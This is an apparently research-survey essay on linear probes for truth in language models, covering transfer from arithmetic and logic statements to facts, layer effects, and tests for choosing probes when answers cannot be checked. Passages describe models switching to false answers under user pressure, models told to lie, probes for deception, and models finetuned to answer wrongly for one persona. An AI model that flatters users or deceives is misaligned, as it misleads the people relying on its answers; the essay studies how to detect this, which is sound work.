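In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching ones with "smaller", then tested the probes on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were right more than 95% of the time with each of three fitting methods.

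Training a probe on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements stops it from relying only on whether the first number is large. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two comparisons, which explains why a probe trained on "larger than" alone got nearly every "smaller than" statement wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both comparisons.

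Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the number direction affects the model's verdicts on Spanish translations. They shifted the activations for each translation along this direction and measured how far the verdict moved from "false" towards "true", or the reverse. With a probe based on average activations, the shift closed 66% of the gap for false statements in the larger model and all of it for true ones. In the smaller model, it closed 26% and 53%. The larger model therefore seems to use something related to this direction when it judges vocabulary.

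### How much the wording explains

*How High Is 0.6?* uses a text-only classifier's score as a floor for judging a probe, and calculates it from the words and short letter sequences in each statement. On number comparisons, the floor is 97–99%, so a high probe score there is weak evidence about the model. The floors are much lower when the classifier has to transfer to a different set of statements:

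| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13-billion model | Probe, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities without "not" | The same cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |

In the first row, the probes achieve 94% of the possible improvement over wording alone, calculated as (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49). In the last row, the text classifier does worse than guessing because it memorised pairs of cities and countries, and adding "not" reverses their labels. The larger model's probe does about as badly.

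A probe could also beat this floor by tracking another feature that the model computes, such as how likely a text is. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between the truth of a translation and the probability the model gave it. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no facts involved, also did well on translations. If likelihood also correlates with truth in the number comparisons, it could account for some of the number probes' 97%.

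Negated translations are a better test because the correlation there is −0.89. After "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean", a model tends to predict the word's real meaning, "nose", which would make the statement false. Tests of a formally trained probe on facts should therefore include negated statements.

### Arithmetic and facts of increasing difficulty

Comparing two numbers takes very little computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used nine sets of statements to find out what happens when the model has to do more:

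| Set | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | Recall a fact |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | Recall a fact and apply "not" |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Recall two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Count, or just check both cities |
| F4 | The same kind of claim about five cities | Count |
| F5 | A claim about six cities and two countries | Count twice |
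| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One calculation |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two calculations |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Three calculations |

False equations missed the right answer by at most 10, so few were obviously wrong. The researchers studied four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe at every layer, using the activations at the end of the text. The figures below come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 32 layers.

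At layer 25, a probe trained on 700 one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. A probe trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the averages rose to about 1.0 for the one-step probe and 0.96 for the two-step probe.

The probes transferred much worse to harder statements. The probe trained on one-step equations lost much of its accuracy on two-step ones, and the probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. With the right prompt, the two-step probe therefore worked better on geography than on three-step equations.

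The researchers also trained a probe directly on each of the harder tasks to test whether a linear probe could read the answers at all. For three-step equations, even that probe reached only 0.59 under the "Is the following correct?" prompt, so little of the answer was linearly readable. For counting among five cities, it reached 0.82, whereas a probe trained on pairs of cities scored 0.57. Some of the answer was therefore readable, but training on the easier task did not produce a probe that could read it.

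The trouble with counting began when the list grew from two cities to three. With two, the model only has to check whether both are in the country, as in F2. Longer lists also make longer statements, so length may contribute as well as difficulty, but adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference.

### How the layer can reverse the result

From layer 4 onwards, the probe trained on simple facts was almost perfect on new facts. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. A researcher who picked one of these layers using only statements without "not" would have missed the problem.

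Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal to two directions. One separates true statements from false ones the same way with or without the word "not", and the other reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explained more than the reversing one. Arithmetic probes became accurate only in later layers, so a layer that works for simple facts may be too early for equations.

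In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain facts about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues attribute this result to the models' ability, but the choice of layer may also affect it. They took the 8B model's activations from about layer 12, where the reversing direction is still strong according to Poulis and colleagues. Probes at a later layer might have worked on the other two topics.

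### From facts to logic and question answering

Bao and colleagues also tested transfer from facts towards logic. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements beat chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", and on three topics they did notably better with "and". This transfer is easier than transfer to a new subject, because the training data covered all the facts in the pairs.

The same probes worked on questions with proposed answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This result is encouraging for formal labels because it shows that clear statements from elsewhere can be better training data than the kind of questions a researcher cares about.

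On trivia questions, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were right. Keeping only the answers that the best-calibrated type of probe scored as more likely true than false raised this to 64.1% and discarded about a fifth of the answers. This filter is useful, but more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

### What an instruction changes

Asking the model to judge a statement can change the direction a probe learns. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained with and without the question pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Probes trained with different wordings of the question were much more alike. A researcher should therefore use the same prompt format for the formal statements and the facts.

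Several controls narrow down the cause of the improvement in transfer:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference to the direction.
- Removing "Answer" brought the direction close to the one found without any instruction.
- Starting with "Read the following sentence" or with a nonsense sentence changed the direction, but transfer stayed about the same as without an instruction.

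The improvement therefore seems to require both a request to judge the statement and a cue to answer. The instruction mainly improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts in the Llama models, and from counting to simple facts in the Gemma models.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares statements about definitions, the physical world, logic, fiction and ethics. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, so transfer between logic and facts worked in both directions. However, the logical statements were easy, such as the pair "99 < 100" and "99 < 90".

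The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer when a user with impressive qualifications preferred a different one. The comparison cases had the same question and user biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. The probes did about as poorly when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which meant the changed answers were false and the unchanged ones true.

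In the second kind of lie, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the dataset labelled true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. Under this labelling, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for doing what the user expects should score near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither.

A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lie together scored high on every kind, so there is a linear direction that works across them. Training on facts or logic alone doesn't reliably find it. Chat training may make that direction harder to find. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on the sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

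A direction that distinguishes true from false statements of every kind isn't necessarily the one that drives the model's answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, shifting activations along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while shifting them along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened it.

### Why two probes can point apart and still agree

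Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict which answers were right. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but did not transfer well in either direction between those sets and the biology questions or two sets of mathematics problems.

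The researchers compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but one pair of general-knowledge probes scored above 0.7. A combination of the directions from six datasets also did not perform as well as a probe trained on the seventh.

Cosine similarity can be misleading because it treats every direction in the activations as equally important. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is

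(1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/10 = −0.8

so they seem almost opposite. But the first axis has a much larger effect on their scores. Weighting each axis by its variance gives

(100 × 1 − 1 × 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83

so the two probes in fact rank most statements similarly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses this weighted version, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores between datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The large difference is plausible, because the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192.

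The 98% is less impressive as a forecast. The weighted similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements, and one of those probes was trained on the same kind of statement as the test. If that probe is accurate, another probe with similar scores will be accurate too. Calculating the similarity therefore requires labels from the target domain, so a researcher can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on uncheckable questions.

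### Statements read and answers produced

A better similarity measure doesn't account for all of the results by Azizian and colleagues, because they also found large drops in AUROC. These drops most likely occurred because their probes classified answers the models had generated, while most of the successful transfers involved statements given to the models as input.

Correctness probes may partly detect a question's difficulty, and what makes a question hard differs between subjects. A trivia question may be hard because it concerns an obscure person, and a mathematics problem because it takes many steps. Probes that relied on these signs of difficulty would point in different directions and transfer badly, even if the model represented truth the same way in both subjects.

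Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested a way to remove such cues. They added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers to trivia questions, then trained a probe to detect whether the added word was right:

| | Followed by "True" | Followed by "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Word is right | Word is wrong |
| Wrong answer | Word is wrong | Word is right |

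Obscure questions are equally common in both groups, so detecting obscurity doesn't help tell the groups apart. In one 2-billion-parameter model, an ordinary correctness probe scored 0.77 on the original trivia set and 0.54 on a set about little-known subjects, while the balanced probe scored 0.76 and 0.65. Balanced probes did better in five of the six transfers to new datasets.

This supports the explanation based on difficulty, but the balanced probes also read the activations at a different word, which could account for some of the gain. The experiment included no formal questions.

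The two sets of probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes and usually transferred better. The exception was a 3-billion-parameter model on the little-known subjects, where the linear probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.67 and the neural network scored 0.57.

The number of training datasets may also matter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on a set of questions about common misconceptions. It was right 82% of the time on new questions from that set but only 54% on eight other datasets. Probes trained on 41 datasets averaged about 70% on the same eight, which came from types of task not used in training. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Azizian and colleagues had only six other datasets for training each transferred probe, which may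 have been too few.

### Which formal labels are most likely to help with facts

One-step statements have the strongest evidence behind them:

| Formal labels | Evidence of transfer to facts |
|---|---|
| Number comparisons in both directions | 97% accuracy on Spanish translations in two models |
| One-step equations | AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, or about 1.0 with an instruction |
| Two-step equations | Weak without an instruction, 0.96 with one |
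| Simple logical statements | Good transfer to definitions, facts and fiction |
| Whether a model solved a mathematics problem | Poor transfer to general knowledge |
| Proofs, program outputs and planted puzzles | Not tested in these studies |

The results suggest that statements about proofs, programs and puzzles should be short, and that the model should be able to work out whether they are true as it reads them. Each label should record whether the statement is true, not whether the model solved a problem. Ten labels from each of 40 templates are probably more useful than 400 from one, and each template should include negated or opposite statements. The researcher should check several layers using both formal and factual statements, then test the chosen probe on negated factual statements and on questions where a user insists on a wrong answer.

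However, people can answer all the formal questions used in successful transfers so far, and most of the factual statements were equally uncontroversial. A human simulator would therefore have transferred just as well. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues raise the same concern about their probes.

Making formal questions harder for people can also make the answers harder for a probe to read, as happened with the three-step equations. This may be less of a problem with more capable models, which can work out more of the answer before writing anything. Nobody appears to have tested whether a probe trained on formal questions that only the model can answer also works on factual statements.

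## Testing whether the choice holds for questions nobody can check

A probe that works on equations may do much worse on facts. Equations can still be a good way to choose among probes, as long as the probe that does best on equations also does best on facts.

### How accuracy can fall while the choice holds

Suppose we test three candidate features on factoring questions, and suppose we could also grade them on medicine and history questions, whose answers no computation can confirm. The figures are invented.

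| Candidate | Factoring | Medicine | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| B | 75% | 62% | 71% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 65% |

A scores highest on the factoring labels. In medicine, A loses 20 points but still beats the others, so the choice holds. In history, the ranking flips and A comes last. This could happen if A tracks whether a calculation comes out right, B tracks the truth but does poorly on arithmetic, and C tracks human opinion.

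The regret of a choice is the accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Here it is zero in medicine and 13 points in history. A choice with zero regret can still be useless. If the candidates scored 53%, 51% and 50% in medicine, A would be the right choice but hardly better than guessing.

Statisticians can partly correct for differences between the labelled questions and the target questions by weighting the labelled ones. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, each labelled item's weight is how many times more common its kind is in the target set. If short questions make up 10% of the labelled set and 50% of the target set, each short question counts five times. But weighting can't make up for kinds of questions that are missing from the labelled set altogether, such as questions about caffeine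 when the set contains only factoring problems.

### How well choices have transferred elsewhere

*Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compares image classifiers for videos from swallowable cameras. The classifiers' ranking on one dataset predicted their ranking on some datasets better than on others, and the only way to find out which was to test on them. One classifier ranked eighth on the original dataset and second on a new one, so a researcher who tested only the original top few on the new dataset would have missed it.

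Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much it helps to choose among probes that detect deception. They trained probes with many pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, then tested them on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen with 150 labelled examples from three datasets | 0.721 |
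| The best probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

The single choice gained 0.032 out of a possible 0.108, or about 30%. The hindsight score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each winner using the same answers they scored it on. But some of the differences are too large to be explained by this. On one set of lies told under pressure, instructions about that kind of lie raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. These probes are meant to detect an intention to deceive, which may vary more between situations than truth does.

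### Choosing with number comparisons

The nearest published test for truth features is the experiment by Canavan and colleagues, who weighted 128 or 256 probes by their scores on labelled number comparisons. They applied the weighted votes, along with other methods, to mathematics, political claims and comment moderation. Their datasets present three challenges that real uncheckable questions may share:

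| Challenge | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature stands out more than truth | A professor's opinion appears beside a mathematics solution | Most methods lost more than ten points |
| Almost all the unlabelled examples have the same answer | At least 99% of the command sequences used for training are safe | All but one method scored at most 0.75 when separating safe sequences from malicious ones |
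| Some questions have no definite answer | Political opinions are mixed with mathematics solutions | Every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics |

Distracting features mattered more when they were more noticeable. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The best weighted votes resisted political leaning but had no such advantage on the online comments. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

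The exception in the second row is a probe trained directly on the number comparisons. It reached 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter one. So training on easy labels did better than using them to weight other probes, even though choosing among probes should need less information from the labels. One possible reason is that many of the candidate probes came from unlabelled commands that were nearly all safe, and there may have been no good probe to choose.

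A weighted vote also doesn't choose a single probe. If one of 128 probes has an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons and the rest have 0.5, the good probe counts 55 times as much as any other but has only 55/(55 + 127), or 30%, of the total weight. The votes' failures therefore don't show that the best-scoring probe would have failed by itself. To test that, a researcher would keep only that probe and measure its regret on each new dataset.

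The third challenge matters even if we have chosen the right feature. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one prompting method, which reused the model's own answers as examples, marked all politically liberal answers as correct. A confident score therefore doesn't show that a question has a true answer, and without labels the failure may go unnoticed.

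### Models with a rival that researchers put there

Some researchers avoid the problem of missing labels by creating the rival feature themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues finetuned (further trained) existing models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and wrongly when it mentions Bob. Bob's mistakes follow a rule. For example, when judging addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 31 + 21 = 52 and accepts 31 + 21 = 62.

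In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. A probe that tracks the model's output instead of the truth should follow Bob's answers. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on the hard questions with Alice in the prompt. The best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores.

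The more useful result for choosing a feature is that, among probes from CCS and a similar label-free method, the score on Alice's easy questions predicted the score on Bob's hard ones well. Among probes trained with labels, it predicted poorly, partly because probes at late layers often tracked Bob's answers. The label-free result is encouraging because a researcher's candidates would also come from label-free searches. But a researcher has to choose within one model, and the comparison pools probes from many models and layers, so some of the agreement may only show that better models score higher on both sets.

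The choice of questions used in the search also matters. CCS recovered 54% of the difference when the researchers fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's. Adding questions that the model answers wrongly gave the search another feature to find. This is a reason to look for candidate features using only checkable questions at first.

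Mallen and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a layer using only labels from the easy questions. The rule picks the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88.

Later work with known rivals has had mixed results. The 2023 experiments also included a detector that flagged Bob's prompts by their unusual activations, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could alert a researcher when the chosen feature is being applied to inputs unlike those it was chosen on. However, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all models and tasks. In the ally-and-rival game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, refitting a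 probe for each of 14 prompts gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The frozen probe transferred better than the refitted ones, but the researcher could confirm this only because the true bit was known.

The rival features in these models are also artificial. Mallen and colleagues did most of their finetuning with a small add-on to the weights. When they changed all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the difference, compared with 76% for the same models with the add-on. A model's picture of human opinion, built up over its whole training, could be harder still to separate from the truth.

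### What training on checkable tasks does to other tasks

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, offers a different kind of evidence. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time. They rewarded it using either a checker that compared its final answer with a reference answer or a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For open-ended conversation, another language model judged how often its answers beat those of a reference model.

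| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Wins in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, with a checker | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with a checker helped with conversation a good deal, but far less than training on conversation did. The same asymmetry appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model and with a second judge.

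If truth features behaved the same way, a choice made with checkable questions would be a weak guide to questions nobody can check. But this evidence is indirect. Unlike choosing a feature, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The conversation score also reflects a judge's preferences, which depend on an answer's tone and helpfulness as well as its truth. A checker that scores only the final number does little to reward better tone. The experiment did not test whether a probe that tracks truth in mathematics also does so in conversation.

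### Are checkable questions special?

A model might handle checkable questions separately because they are precise, they have definite answers, and people and programs often solve them by searching through possibilities. By contrast, the claim "Caffeine improves learning in college students" doesn't specify how much caffeine, what kind of learning, or what the comparison is. A feature could track whether a derivation works without indicating whether the caffeine claim is true.

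On the other hand, ordinary text often mixes calculation with fact. A medical article may calculate a dose and then state its effect, and an error in either makes the conclusion wrong. A single feature that tracks whether both are correct would be useful for predicting such text.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* presents evidence for both views. The researchers trained a probe on several kinds of truths and lies together, removed the probe's direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions all worked well across every kind. After removing four of these general directions, the researchers searched each kind separately and found directions that were accurate on that kind but close to chance on the others. This shows that specialised directions can exist beside general ones, but the researchers were deliberately looking for them, so a search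 without labels might not find them.

Formal labels alone can't separate a general truth feature from one that works only on formal statements. Adding a few dozen simple facts can separate them, because the formal-only feature will be near chance on those facts. But the simple facts can't rule out a feature that tracks the truth in formal questions and popular opinion elsewhere, because popular opinion is right about simple facts.

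The reliance on search is probably the least important of the three differences. A question is useful for choosing a feature only if the model can answer it without a long search, so the filtering already removes most questions that need one. A researcher can reduce vagueness by replacing the caffeine claim with a prediction about a particular trial, such as whether students given 200 milligrams would score higher on a named test than students given none. This doesn't work for political opinions that have no true answer, so the researcher should leave them out.

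### The stand-in test

A researcher can test a choice by treating a checkable domain as if nobody could check it:

1. Collect several domains with trusted labels, such as factoring, program outputs, theorems and planted puzzles.
2. Set one domain aside and hide its labels, including from anyone who tunes the probes.
3. Use labels from the other domains to choose the candidate, the layer, the prompt and the end of the probe that means "true".
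4. Record the chosen candidate's answers on the hidden domain, and those of all its rivals.
5. Reveal the labels and calculate the regret. Compare it with the average regret of a random choice.
6. Repeat the test with each of the other domains set aside.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* follows this pattern on a smaller scale. It sets aside each of its 30 logical structures in turn and picks the probe's layer using only the other 29. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all 30 rounds gave the same layer, and the probes had an AUROC of 0.964 on the held-out structures. However, moving to a new structure is much easier than moving to a new domain.

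Prompts should end with the same question in every domain. Mallen and colleagues found that, in one model, CCS recovered 67% of the difference with a single template and none of it with a mixture of templates. When each of the varied prompts ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%.

Here is an invented result for two candidates, D and E:

| Hidden domain | D and E on the other three | D and E on the hidden domain | Regret |
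|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 77% and 73% | 90% and 70% | 0 |
| Program outputs | 80% and 72% | 80% and 75% | 0 |
| Theorems | 83% and 68% | 70% and 85% | 15 points |
| Puzzles | 80% and 77% | 80% and 60% | 0 |

Choosing by the labels selects D every time. The average regret is less than four points, but D was a very poor choice for theorems, so the researcher should publish every row, not just the average. The theorem row matters most if the uncheckable questions resemble theorems more than puzzles.

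More questions per domain make each row more precise, but the number of domains limits how far the result generalizes. If the choice held in only half of all domains, it would still hold in all four of a random set about 6% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten with 95% confidence would take 29 domains in a row without a failure. Even then, the domains would have to be a random sample of the subjects people care about, and a set of formal problems is far from that.

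Adding one very different domain is therefore better than adding several more kinds of puzzle. The most useful domain isn't formal and has known answers that people usually get wrong. Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote comes close, because people were right 60% of the time and a model 80%. A feature that combines formal truth with popular opinion should score about 60% on this task, and a truth feature about 80%. Detecting a gap of that size with eight candidates takes about 330 labelled pairs. Results of experiments that finished after the model's training data ended would also work, if the model can predict them better than experts can.

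As with any other labelled questions, a simulated person who has seen the evidence for each answer would also pass every round.
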